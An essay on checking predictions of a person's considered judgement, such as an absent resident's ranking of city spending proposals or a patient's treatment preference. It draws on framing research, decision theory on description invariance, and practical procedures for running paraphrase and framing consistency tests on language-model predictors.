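# Consistency checks on predictions of a person's considered judgement: what passing and failing them shows

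## What is a prediction of considered judgement, and why can it not simply be checked?

A person's *considered judgement* on a question is what they would conclude after adequate information, time and reflection. A *response* is what they say when asked now, without that reflection. A prediction of considered judgement is a claim about what the person would conclude, and the *predictor* is whoever or whatever makes it, such as a spouse at a hospital bed, a statistical model, or a language model with access to much of what the person has said and written. If the person would reach a mistaken conclusion after a week of honest study, a good predictor gives that mistaken conclusion.

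Suppose a city is holding a citizens' assembly, in which a sample of residents studies an issue together and then makes a recommendation. The assembly has to rank ten spending proposals, including a night bus, longer opening hours at a clinic and new flood barriers. Ana, a retired nurse who lives in the city, cannot attend, so the organisers ask a predictor how she would rank the proposals after studying them for a week. If they telephoned her this afternoon, her response would be to put the clinic first. After a week with the budgets, she might still put it first, or she might learn that the clinic is short of staff rather than hours and drop it to sixth.

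How much reflection counts as adequate is a matter of choice. In *implementing our considered judgment*, Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, sets a very high standard. He imagines a person who has a few days to consider a question and may reason, write programs, run experiments and talk to friends. The person can also ask an imaginary helper any other question and immediately receive their own considered judgement on it, reached by the same procedure. Christiano writes R[J] for the answers the person would give while free to consult a set of answers J. When R[J] = J, more thinking changes nothing, and J counts as considered judgement. At least one such J always exists, but Christiano admits that it could be bad, because a harmful answer that leads the person to repeat it, whatever the question, would also satisfy the equation. Ana's week of study is a lower standard that somebody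 could in principle carry out.

### Why there is usually no answer to compare with

We can't check the prediction about Ana by waiting, as we could with a weather forecast, because she never does the week of study. People mostly ask for such predictions when the reflection is not going to happen.

When patients lose the capacity to make medical decisions, a relative often has to decide for them, and is usually expected to choose as the patient would have chosen. Relatives often get this wrong, so Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, which would infer a patient's likely choice from surveys and demographic facts. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend a personalised version that uses a language model further trained on data about the individual patient. Their version remains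 a proposal, but another team has built a similar prototype with an accuracy of up to 70.6%, which matches or beats typical estimates of human surrogates' accuracy.

Earp and colleagues concede that nobody can validate such a predictor to everyone's satisfaction. The patient may have left no record of what they wanted, and cannot confirm a prediction now. If doctors withhold treatment and the patient dies, nobody can ask later. If the patient recovers, the illness may have changed them so much that their answer differs from the one they would have given before. The best substitute Earp and colleagues offer is to give hypothetical scenarios to people who can still decide, and see which predictor comes closest to their answers. This is a fair way to rank predictors, but it tests them against healthy volunteers' responses to a questionnaire, and those volunteers might answer differently after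 a week of talking to doctors and family.

When the reflection could take place, it would take a lot of time. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a project page from Ought, a research organisation interested in automating deliberation, estimates that one carefully researched judgement could take five hours. Citizens' assemblies take a few weekends and involve a few dozen people, as Joseph Low and Oscar Duys note in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* (2026). If Ana had to spend a week verifying each of a predictor's answers, the predictor would save her no time.

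Reflection can also change the person who does it. Low and Duys give an example from a deliberation on banning social media for under-15s. Asking a parent about children's mental health online nudges them towards a ban, while asking the same parent whether the state should decide what teenagers do online nudges them away from it. If a single question can do that, a week of briefings can presumably do more. Ana can go through that week only once, so nobody can find out whether different experts, or different neighbours at the table, would have led her to a different conclusion.

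Deliberative polls come closest to an exception. The political scientist James Fishkin developed this method, in which organisers survey a representative group, give its members time and resources to consider an issue, and then survey them again. *DeliberationBench* (2026) cites research in which average opinions quite often moved substantially between the two surveys, so a predictor that repeats people's first answers will often get their second answers wrong.

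Two teams have used such polls to test language models, and the models did badly. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) gave five models the demographic profiles of American voters who took part in a 2019 poll, America in One Room. The models answered the same questions before and after a balanced briefing. On five statements about the opposing party, the real voters became slightly less hostile, by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 10. The simulated voters of one model, GPT-5.1, became more hostile, by 0.50. Those of three other models became less hostile, but by five to seven times as much as the real voters, and those of the fifth hardly changed. These models are no longer the newest, and the real voters deliberated together, while the simulated voters in the main test did not. Still, *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports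 a similar failure with newer models and richer data. It gave AI agents the survey records of 498 real respondents from a 2017 Korean poll about two nuclear reactors, and the agents reproduced neither the panel's starting opinions nor how they changed.

Both studies compare groups, and Ana took part in neither. A model could predict the average shift correctly and still be wrong about every participant.

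One could also audit a predictor by sampling. Christiano imagines a machine that predicts the person's answer to 99% of questions and has the person think through the other 1%, chosen at random. His first version drew the audit questions from all possible questions. He noticed that nearly all of these are gibberish, so a predictor could be wrong about every meaningful question and still have an excellent record. He fixes this by drawing the audit questions from the same distribution as the questions the machine actually has to answer, but the person must still think through the 1%.

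### Predicting slow judgements from fast ones

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues at Oxford and Ought tried to reduce the number of considered judgements that must be collected. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018) calls a judgement fast if it takes roughly 30 seconds or less, and slow if it may involve long reasoning, research or discussion. Fast judgements are much easier to collect, and the group's idea was that they carry information about the same person's slow ones. With many fast judgements and a few slow ones, an algorithm might learn when a person's fast judgement is a good guide to their slow one.

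They built two tasks. In Fermi, people judged without looking anything up whether one quantity was smaller than another, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. In Politifact, people judged whether a politician's or journalist's statement was true, and could search the web. They gave each answer as a probability. On Fermi questions, people had 15 seconds for the fast judgement, 60 more for a medium one and 180 more for the slow one. On Politifact, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The team collected 18,577 judgements from 619 people on Fermi and 7,974 from 594 people on Politifact.

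Write h(q, u, t) for the probability that person u gives on question q at stage t, where t = 2 is the slow stage, and ĥ(q, u, 2) for the algorithm's prediction of the slow judgement. The team held back some of the slow judgements and scored each algorithm by the average of

[h(q, u, 2) − ĥ(q, u, 2)]²

over the ones it had held back, so that lower is better. Here, for once, predictions of slow thinking met the real thing. To imitate a world in which slow judgements are scarce, the team also hid most of them during training. In the harshest condition it removed the medium and slow judgements for 90% of question-and-person pairs, and the slow ones alone for another 7%.

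A predictor that always says 50% scores 0.138 on Fermi and 0.137 on Politifact (lower is better). The best algorithm did somewhat better, scoring 0.098 and 0.123 with all the training data, and 0.114 and 0.127 in the harshest condition. But it pooled everybody's judgements on the same question and ignored who was answering, so it used no information about the individual whose slow judgement it was predicting. Knowing the true answer is also a poor way to predict what a person will conclude, because people hedge and make mistakes. A "clairvoyant" predictor that always gave the true answer with full confidence scored 0.216 and 0.242, far worse than always saying 50%.

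Evans and colleagues thought their dataset was unlikely to be a good testing ground. Slow judgements were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than they had hoped, and people could stop early, so a "slow" judgement might take half a minute. Differences between people were hard to tell from noise. Half the participants answered five questions or fewer, and the data were consistent with the better two-thirds all being equally skilled. With fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the algorithms could not learn much from the content of the questions. Evans and colleagues suggested using tasks where working longer helps more, collecting far more data per person, and asking questions of taste or usefulness instead of questions of fact. They had tried asking researchers how useful a paper was for their own work, but too few volunteers took part.

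Language models have since removed much of the difficulty with reading the questions. The other two faults have to do with people, so a better model does not fix them. The judgements in the study took at most eight minutes, far less than Ana's week.

### Predictors that already speak for people

None of this has delayed applications. A *digital twin* is a language model that receives data about one real person and answers as that person would. Low and Duys name three start-ups, Artificial Societies, Simile and Aaru, that build twins of individuals and whole populations to predict behaviour. Some twins reproduce survey answers well, but these are responses rather than considered judgements.

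Low and Duys's own platform, Habermolt, goes further and lets the model take part in decisions (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026, *HABERMOLT*). An AI agent interviews its user and keeps notes. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open deliberations and joins those for which it rates its notes as sufficient. In each one, it writes an opinion on the user's behalf and ranks the statements the group might adopt. The user does not have to be present or even know about the discussion. When the paper was written, the platform had run 140 deliberations with 159 agents.

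Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone resembled one another more than opinions written after an interview on the topic (average similarity was 0.745 against 0.649, though only 33 opinions followed an interview). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase, although nearly all the agents had substantial notes. Low and colleagues treat similarity as an imperfect sign of misrepresentation, but it suggests that the opinions reflected the model's own habits where they should have reflected the users' views.

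On Habermolt, unlike in the hospital, the person can object, by editing or withdrawing anything their agent has written. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the platform, 8 had ever revised one. The other 83 may have approved of what their agents wrote, or may not have been paying attention. Even a revision is hard to interpret, because it could mean that the agent got the user's view wrong or that the user's view has changed. And a user who glances at an opinion and corrects it is comparing it with their immediate response, not their considered judgement. Low and colleagues point out that a central justification for deliberation is that it transforms what people think. On Habermolt, the agents do most of the deliberating.

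### Testing the answers against each other

Without Ana's considered judgement to hand, one can still ask the predictor several related questions and see whether the answers fit together. A *consistency check* is a rule about how they must fit. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, give the general form. Let F(x) be the predictor's answer to question x. A check pairs a relation R among questions with a relation S among answers, and requires that

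R(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ S(F(x₁), …, F(xₙ)).

A consistency check requires that whenever questions stand in relation R, their answers stand in relation S. Suppose the predictor gives a probability of 0.7 that Ana would rank the clinic above the night bus, and 0.5 that she would not. Here R is "the second question is the negation of the first" and S is "the two probabilities add up to 1". The predictor's probabilities add up to 1.2, which is a *violation*. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) ran such checks on chess engines and forecasting models. They explain that a violation shows that at least one of the answers is wrong, but not which one. Paleka and colleagues add a tolerance, because a model's answers vary when the same question is repeated (*repeat noise*). In their scheme, a pair like 0.50 and 0.51 passes, and failure starts at about 0.5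 and 0.6.

The method comes from software engineering, where an oracle is anything that can tell a correct output from an incorrect one. In *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues define the oracle problem as the situation where no oracle exists or using it takes too many resources. Ana's missing week fits the definition well.

*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed a way to test programs whose output is hard to check directly. Suppose a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network of two-way roads reports a distance p from x to y. In a large network, nobody can easily confirm that no shorter route exists. But the distance from y back to x must also be p, and if the reported route passes through v, the distances from x to v and from v to y must add up to p. The paper gives a short program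 with a planted fault that makes it overwrite distances it has already found, when it should keep the smaller of the old and new values. For one pair of points it returns 34, which is a plausible number. Running the journey backwards and in separate legs exposes the fault without the tester needing to know the true distance.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, describe relations like these as *necessary* conditions. A condition is necessary for correctness if nothing can be correct without meeting it, and *sufficient* if meeting it guarantees correctness. The backwards-journey rule is necessary but not sufficient. A program that doubles every distance passes it, because the program gives the same wrong number in both directions. Its separate legs also still add up to its wrong total.

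A set of predictions is *coherent* if it passes all the consistency checks applied to it, and *faithful* if it matches the person's actual considered judgements. Predictions can be coherent without being faithful. For example, ten proposals can be ranked without ties in 3,628,800 ways. All of these rankings are free of contradiction, but at most one matches Ana's considered judgement.

There are four kinds of check for predictors like Ana's. Framing checks describe the same options with a different emphasis and test whether the predicted ranking changes. For instance, flood barriers can be described as protecting 90 homes in 100 or as leaving 10 in 100 to flood. Paraphrase checks reword the question without shifting the emphasis. Transitivity checks compare options in sets of three. If the predictor says that Ana prefers the clinic to the bus and the bus to the barriers, it should also say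 that she prefers the clinic to the barriers. If it says that she prefers the barriers to the clinic, the three answers form a *cycle*. Reasons checks compare the reasons the predictor attributes to Ana with her *stated reasons*, the reasons she herself gives, so they require input from Ana as well as from the predictor.

A check is only as good as the claim that correct answers would pass it. For route lengths, that claim follows from the definition of distance, but it is less certain for language. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) reports about 560,000 tests of this type on three language models, which broke the expected relation 18% of the time on average. When researchers reviewed 937 of the violations by hand, they found that only about 62% were real errors. In some of the others, the rewording had changed the meaning, or both answers were acceptable. With Ana, what counts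 as the same question also depends partly on her. A retired nurse might notice whether a proposal uses "patients" or "service users", though most people would not.

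## Which changes to a question should leave this person's judgement unchanged?

Framing and paraphrase checks both assume that a person's preference between options should not depend on how the options are described. Decision theorists call this rule *description invariance*, and the economist Kenneth Arrow calls it extensionality. In *Risk Perception in Psychology and Economics* (1981), Arrow considers the rule so basic to rationality that we hardly notice it. He gives the example of a shopper whose income doubles on the same day as all prices. She can afford exactly the same baskets of goods as before, so economists assume that she buys the same one, although every figure in her budget has changed.

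The best-known evidence that people break the rule comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981). They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that programme A would save 200 people, while B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72% chose A. A separate group of 155 read that 400 people would die under programme C, while D had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose C. But if 200 of the 600 live, 400 die, so A and C seem to be the same programme, and so do B and D.

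Each student saw only one version, so the experiment did not show any individual contradicting themselves. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have switched between the certain programme and the gamble if given the other version.

Doctors' choices also depend on how medical statistics are worded. Arrow describes a study of the choice between surgery and radiation for cancer. Of every 100 patients, 90 survive the operation and 34 are alive after five years, while all 100 survive radiation and 22 are alive after five years. In the study, 84% of physicians preferred surgery when shown the numbers of survivors, and 50% did when shown the numbers of deaths.

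In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman (1986) let the person who is choosing determine whether two descriptions are equivalent. If she would, on reflection, regard them as versions of the same problem, they should lead her to the same choice, even if she never reflects on them. On this definition, whether two questions are equivalent for Ana also depends on her considered judgement, although that is a much smaller question than how to rank ten spending proposals.

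Some inconsistencies fail this test for practically everyone. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two choices at once. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. 73% picked the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% picked the opposite combination, which gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, and so is $10 better whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman showed another 86 people the two combinations already added up, all of them took the better one. People are very surprised to learn what they have done, and nobody defends it by saying that the $10 didn't matter to them.

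### When the wordings only look equivalent

The disease problem is less clear-cut. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* points out that the description of programme A accounts for 200 people and leaves out the other 400, whereas the description of the gamble accounts for everybody. A reader could take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be, and "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will. On these readings A is better than C, so it is sensible to pick A in one version and the gamble in the other.

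David Mandel tested this by asking people how they had read the numbers. *Communicating numeric quantities in context* (Mandel, 2015) describes an experiment he had run the year before with a very similar problem, involving 600 people in a war-torn region. In that experiment, 64% of participants read the number in the certain option as "at least", 30% as "exactly" and 6% as "at most". The framing effect appeared only among those who read it as "at least". Mandel then completed the certain option to state that 200 people would be saved and 400 would not. Only 24% now read the number as "at least", and the wording no longer affected what people chose.

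Other researchers doubt that this explains the whole effect. Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated another of Mandel's experiments, in which he had added the word "exactly" to the options. They used about 98 people per version, compared with Mandel's 38 or so, and still found a strong framing effect. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, gave 1,697 American adults choices about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the usual incomplete descriptions, 24% chose the gamble when the wording was about gains and 48% when it was about losses. When DeKay stated both halves of every option, the figures were 25% and 35%. Completing the descriptions reduced the gap from 24 percentage points to 10.

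Anyone testing a predictor can easily apply this by stating in both versions that the flood barriers protect exactly 90 homes in 100 and leave exactly 10 to flood, and changing only which number comes first. The predictor should then treat the two versions as the same promise. It could fairly treat them as different promises if one mentioned only the 90 homes protected and the other only the 10 left to flood.

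Even complete descriptions can differ in what they suggest, because speakers choose their words for a reason and listeners can often guess it. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, call two wordings *information equivalent* if listeners can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker picked. They argue that a framing effect counts against someone's rationality only if the wordings are equivalent in this stricter sense. Suppose a basketball player makes 40% of his shots and misses 60%. People rate him higher when they hear the first figure. Leong and colleagues (2017) found that speakers tend to mention the shots a player makes when he is doing well compared with others, and that listeners pick up on this, so "makes 40%" suggests that 40% is good. According to Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), "75% lean" may similarly suggest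 that ground beef is usually less lean than that.

A council that writes "protects 90 homes in 100" may be hinting that other schemes protect fewer. If Ana heard only that sentence on the telephone, she could reasonably take the hint. After a week with the engineers' reports, she would know how the barriers compare with other schemes, so the hint would add nothing. There is therefore less reason for a prediction of her considered judgement to change with the wording than for a prediction of her response on the telephone. However, the predictor may have only the sentence and not the reports, in which case the hint could still be informative. The tester can deal with this by including the comparison with other schemes in both versions of the question, or by stating in both that a coin toss decided the wording.

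*Description invariance* (Fisher, 2023) builds such exceptions into the principle. Under this version, a person should judge a thing the same way under two descriptions unless two conditions both hold. First, she doesn't know that the descriptions refer to the same thing, or doesn't know that the circumstances are the same. Second, she thinks the things or circumstances may differ in a way that would justify different judgements. A student who doesn't know that Cicero and Tully were one man, and who has read different speeches under each name, is therefore justified in rating Cicero the better orator. But a shopper who has just tried on a yellow dress isn't justified in saying that it fits better once she hears that it is by Givenchy, because the brand, though new to her, has nothing to do with the fit.

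### Valuing one outcome differently under two descriptions

In all of these defences the person sees, or thinks she sees, a difference in the facts. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further and argues that someone who knows that two descriptions fit the same outcome can still rationally value it differently under each. One of his examples is Agamemnon, the Greek king who must sacrifice his daughter before his fleet can sail. Agamemnon prefers following the will of the goddess Artemis to failing his ships and people, and he prefers failing his ships and people to murdering his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical, and he thinks they can be rational because each description brings out reasons that bear on the decision.

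Ana could be in a similar but milder position. She might put the flood barriers above the night bus when she thinks of them as protecting her neighbours, but below it when she thinks of them as public money for people who bought cheap houses on a flood plain.

A 2022 article by Bermúdez drew 27 published commentaries. In *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, Mandel (2022) objects that Bermúdez says very little about whether the descriptions used in framing experiments are equivalent. If they are not, the experiments show nothing about framing effects or human rationality. Fisher similarly sees little reason to relax description invariance to fit human behaviour until someone has shown that people systematically violate it. One can also object to the Agamemnon case directly. Agamemnon knows that both descriptions fit the same act, so he can consider it under both at once and ask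 whether it is better or worse overall than abandoning the expedition.

That objection assumes there is an answer for him to find. Sher and McKenzie (2022), in *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects*, observe that description invariance presupposes *complete* preferences, and they doubt that a rational person must either prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. If Agamemnon has never settled how to weigh his daughter against his army, he has no overall preference that the wording could contradict, and the wording may simply determine which option he favours. Żuradzki (2022), in *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons*, thinks that Bermúdez claims too little, and that moral reasons may also explain the shifts in many of the classic experiments. I find this harder to accept for the disease problem, since a moral reason to take the gamble would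 normally apply under both wordings.

This argument makes little difference to testing a predictor. The organisers asked for one ranking of ten proposals, so the flood barriers can take only one place in it. If a predictor ranks them second under one description and seventh under another, the organisers have to choose between two answers. Whether the predictor should copy an inconsistency of Ana's own is a separate question. Bermúdez's argument still affects how to ask Ana about equivalence, because she may agree that two wordings describe the same barriers and yet insist that the difference in wording matters.

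### Details that matter to one person and not to another

Suppose a tester changes the sponsor of the proposal for longer clinic hours from the nurses' union to the company that owns the building. A resident who looks only at costs and benefits would ignore this. Ana, a retired nurse, may trust the union to know whether there are enough staff to cover the extra hours, so she may rank the proposal lower when the union no longer sponsors it.

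Whether it matters who carries out a proposal, whom it helps and when also depends on the person. Ana may not care whether the council or a contractor runs the night bus, while a neighbour who lost a job to outsourcing cares a great deal. Someone who thinks the poorest district should come first will want to know before anything else which streets the barriers protect, but this makes no difference to someone who only counts the homes protected. A two-year delay might be trivial to a resident of 30 and decisive for one of 85.

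Psychologists have found that some of these details affect people's answers on average. According to *Reference-Point Theory*, the size of the framing effect in the disease problem depends on how desirable the victims are and how soon the outcomes arrive. But these averages don't show which differences Ana would stand by on reflection. If a tester wrongly assumes that the sponsor doesn't matter to her, a predictor that correctly accounts for her concern fails the check, while one with no information about her passes.

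The changes a tester might make fall into three groups.

| Change | Examples from Ana's proposals | What it means if the predicted ranking changes |
|---|---|---|
| Safe for nearly everyone | Writing "£2 million" for "£2,000,000"; reordering the list, with a note that the order is random | Almost certainly an error |
| Dependent on the person | Writing "service users" for "patients"; naming a different sponsor; finishing the barriers in 2031 instead of 2029 | An error only if Ana considers the change irrelevant |
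| Never safe | Protecting 80 homes in 100 instead of 90; writing that the clinic "may" open on Sundays instead of "will" | No evidence of an error, because the facts have changed |

A reordered list needs the note because readers may otherwise assume the council put its favourites at the top. The unsafe changes mostly happen by accident, when somebody rewrites a sentence and drops an "up to" or a "not".

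### If any difference can count, nothing is inconsistent

Letting the person decide what matters creates a problem, which the philosopher John Broome set out in *Weighing Goods* (1991). In his example, a man called Maurice picks visiting Rome over mountaineering in the Alps because mountains frighten him. He picks staying at home over visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he picks the Alps over staying at home because he thinks staying would be cowardly. His preferences therefore form a cycle.

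Maurice can reply that staying at home is cowardly when he has turned down the Alps and not when he has turned down Rome. These are two different outcomes, so he has not gone round in a circle. This seems fair, but anybody can say the same about any cycle. Write A(B) for "getting A when the alternative was B", and ≻ for "is preferred to". A cycle among A, B and C then becomes

A(B) ≻ B(A), B(C) ≻ C(B), C(A) ≻ A(C).

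There are now six outcomes, and each appears in only one comparison, so the judgements cannot violate transitivity. Description invariance becomes impossible to violate in the same way. If "barriers that protect 90 homes" and "barriers that leave 10 homes to flood" count as different outcomes, a predictor can rank one second and the other seventh without contradicting itself. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović examines attempts to save principles such as transitivity from counterexamples by describing outcomes more finely, and discusses Broome's warning that this can leave the principles empty.

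Broome's remedy is to count two outcomes as distinct only if it could be rational to prefer one to the other. Otherwise reason requires indifference between them, and they count as the same outcome. He calls these restrictions *rational requirements of indifference*. If avoiding cowardice is a good reason for a preference, then Maurice's two ways of staying at home are distinct outcomes and his preferences are not cyclic. They would be cyclic if he cared only about the colour of the travel brochures, because that would not make the outcomes distinct.

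But then somebody has to decide what it is rational to care about. Broome uses this point against a view associated with David Hume, that any preferences are acceptable as long as they are consistent with each other. If we have to rule out some preferences before we can say what consistency is, then consistency can't be the only requirement. A tester has a more practical problem, because the predictor has to reproduce even Ana's mistakes. If the tester decides that it is irrational to care who sponsors the clinic, and Ana would care even after a week of study, the test measures the predictor's agreement with the tester rather than with Ana.

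*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* defends the Humean view against Broome. According to the paper, standard decision theory assumes that the description of a decision problem already captures everything relevant to the agent. This suggests that Ana could say which differences are relevant to her, and the tester could then strictly apply the consistency checks to options described in her terms.

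Broome would point out that some of these differences never show up in anyone's choices. Nobody can offer Maurice a choice between staying at home having refused Rome and staying at home having refused the Alps, and nobody will offer Ana a choice between the same barriers under two descriptions. She can still say whether she cares about the difference, but people's answers can be careless or self-serving, so it matters when and how the tester asks.

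### Ask first, test afterwards

Ana's statement can replace Broome's requirements if she makes it before anyone knows which predictions it will count against. A workable procedure has five steps.

1. Write the pairs of wordings. Discard any pair in which a relevant fact changes, and give both halves of every number.
2. Show Ana one wording from each pair, mixed in with other questions, and ask what she takes it to mean. Does "protects 90 homes" mean at least 90, exactly 90 or at most 90? Does the sentence suggest anything about who is behind the proposal? Ask about the other wording on another day.
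3. Show her both wordings together and ask whether the difference could give her a reason to rank the proposal differently. She answers yes, no or unsure, and can add a line of explanation.
4. Date her answers and lock them before she or the tester sees any predictions.
5. Test the predictor only on the pairs where she read both wordings the same way and answered no, and report how many of these there were.

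Step 2 uses separate readings to address an objection from Fisher. Several studies have found that people mostly stop giving different answers once they have considered both versions of a problem. Fisher suggests that this may be because they now read the sentences differently, not because they have noticed a mistake. Someone who sees "made 40%" next to "missed 60%" will probably take both figures as exact, though she could reasonably have read either one alone as a minimum. People may also be unable to report this change. A predictor usually gets one wording at a time, so it matters how Ana reads each wording on its own.

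Step 3 asks about reasons, not just whether the two descriptions mean the same, because someone like Bermúdez's Agamemnon would say they do and still value them differently. Kahneman, whom Fisher quotes, also thought the decision maker should determine whether the differences matter enough to justify different choices. It also helps to include a few pairs with an obvious answer, such as two identical sentences, or two that are identical except that one doubles the cost. If Ana calls the identical sentences different, she has probably stopped reading carefully.

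Locking the answers stops people from explaining failures away. If Ana saw, before answering, that the predictor had moved the barriers from second place to seventh, she might decide that the wording had mattered to her all along. A developer who already had the results could find a relevant difference behind every violation. The count in step 5 guards against having too few pairs left to test. If Ana answers yes to nearly every pair, the predictor has almost no chance to fail, and a perfect score on three remaining pairs shows little.

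Her answers in step 3 are still responses, while Tversky and Kahneman's definition refers to what she would think on reflection. The gap between the two is probably smaller here, because a few minutes is more reasonable for considering one difference in wording than ten spending proposals. But in a week of study, Ana might learn that the company sponsoring the clinic has abandoned similar projects elsewhere, and start to care about a detail she had dismissed. A violation on a pair she accepted is therefore good evidence of an error, but the predictor's developer could still rebut it by showing that study would have changed her mind about the pair.

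### When the person's view of equivalence is unstable

Ana may say on Monday that it makes no difference whether a proposal mentions "patients" or "service users", and say on Thursday that it does. Asking her about each pair of wordings twice, some days apart, can find many of these cases. How to handle them depends on why she changed her answer.

Sometimes she reads the sentence differently the second time. Her answers in step 2 should show this, and the tester can rewrite the sentence and ask again. Sometimes she has learned something in between, for example that the clinic uses "service users" for people it no longer treats in person. Later tests should then use her newer answer. Earlier results should stay on record with the answer used at the time, because otherwise a change of mind could erase a bad result.

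She may also be undecided. If Sher and McKenzie are right that rational preferences can be incomplete, there may be no fact yet about whether the difference matters to her. Taking the more common of her answers would assign her a rule she hasn't settled on, so the tester should leave the pair out of the count of passes and failures. The pair can still show a fault in the predictor. If it is 95% confident that Ana would rank the clinic first under one wording, and 95% confident that she would not under the other, its predictions imply that she has a settled view of the difference when she does not.

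The tester needs to decide on these exclusions before seeing any predictions, for the same reason that Ana's answers have to be locked. Otherwise the tester could easily label pairs unstable because the predictor got them wrong. If most of Ana's answers are unstable, the tester can use only the changes that are safe for nearly everyone. The same is true for a hospital patient who can no longer answer, unless they said earlier which differences mattered to them.

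## How are framing and paraphrase tests run on a predictor?

Once Ana has locked her answers about which wordings are equivalent, the tester gives the predictor both wordings of each pair and counts the pairs on which its prediction changes. Each change is a *flip*, and the *flip rate* is the share of pairs with a flip.

The tester should count paraphrases, frames and formats separately, because a predictor can be stable under one but not another. A paraphrase changes only the words, a frame changes the emphasis, and a new format changes only the form of the answer, for example from a choice between A and B to a paragraph of free text.

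### Setting up the test

Language models can quickly write hundreds of variants, but some will change the meaning, so the tester has to check them before showing them to Ana. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a model paraphrase questions of fact and mathematics, and discarded any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. A model then judged whether the two versions asked for exactly the same information, and a separate program tested whether each version implied the other. When people reviewed about 1,250 pairs, they agreed that the versions matched in 92–98% of cases, depending on the dataset. So even after careful filtering, a few pairs in a hundred may differ in meaning, and a good predictor may answer those differently.

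It also helps to include some pairs of questions that differ in meaning. A predictor that answers "yes" to everything never flips, so it gets a perfect score on paraphrases. But it would also say "yes" both when asked whether Ana would rank the clinic above the bus and when asked whether she would rank it below.

The order of the options matters too. If the tester always lists the clinic first, a predictor that favours the first option will seem to have a firm view about the clinic. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, measured the effect of this and other changes on four families of open models, with the randomness in their answers switched off. For each question, they calculated the share of variants that produced the most common answer, so a score of 1 means the answer never changed. On questions of opinion and value, the average score was 0.888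 for paraphrases, 0.771 for new answer labels, 0.743 for changes of layout and 0.328 for reordered options.

The tester should therefore shuffle the order and labels from one pair to the next, and translate "A" and "B" back into the names of the proposals before counting. *QSTN* (2025) describes a tool that can do the shuffling. Both wordings in a pair should have the same order and labels. Otherwise, a flip could come from the order instead of the wording.

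Each query should go into a new conversation that contains the same information about Ana and none of the predictor's earlier answers. According to *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), a model's earlier answers affect its later ones, and the effect varies between models. If the conversation already contains an answer that puts the clinic first, the predictor might repeat that answer to be consistent, and the tester would mistake the repetition for a stable prediction.

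Finally, the tester repeats some questions in the same words, also in new conversations, to measure repeat noise. People have repeat noise too. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, used a survey that asked Americans the same political questions twice, ten days apart, and their answers crossed the scale's midpoint 8.1% of the time. For people simulated by the model Qwen with the usual methods, the rate was 14.9–18.1%. Bang and colleagues could make these simulated people answer about as steadily as real ones, but the correlations between their opinions then became less realistic. Low repeat noise makes a test's results easier to interpret, but it is not evidence that the predictions are right.

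### A worked example

Ten proposals allow 45 pairwise comparisons. Suppose the tester picks 20 of these and writes five paraphrases of each question, which gives 100 pairs of an original and a paraphrase. If the predictor's answer differs between the original and the paraphrase in 12 of those pairs, the apparent failure rate is 12%.

The tester then asks the original questions twice each, in identical words, until there are 100 of these pairs too. The answer flips in 10 of them, so about 10 flips would be expected in the 100 paraphrase pairs even if rewording made no difference. Only the other two flips in the paraphrase pairs could be due to the wording. With 100 pairs of each type, the margin of error on the difference is about 9 percentage points either way, so two extra flips could easily be chance. If 30 paraphrase pairs had flipped, the difference would be 20 points, and chance would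 be a poor explanation.

This test did not find an effect of wording, but there may still be one. The margin is also too optimistic, because the five paraphrases of one question are not independent. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that mild disagreement from a user affected a model's answers about 40 percentage points more on questions where the model was close to undecided. All 12 flips might come from three comparisons where the predictor is close to undecided.

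Flip rates have another weakness. Suppose the predictor says "clinic" with probability p under one wording and q under the other. Its two answers differ with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

If p and q are both 0.95, the answers differ 9.5% of the time, which is close to the tester's 10 in 100. If the paraphrase lowers q to 0.85, they differ 18.5% of the time. But if p is 0.5, they differ half the time whatever q is, so the flip rate stays the same even when the wording has a large effect. For close comparisons, it is better to ask the question at least ten times in each wording and compare how often the predictor says "clinic".

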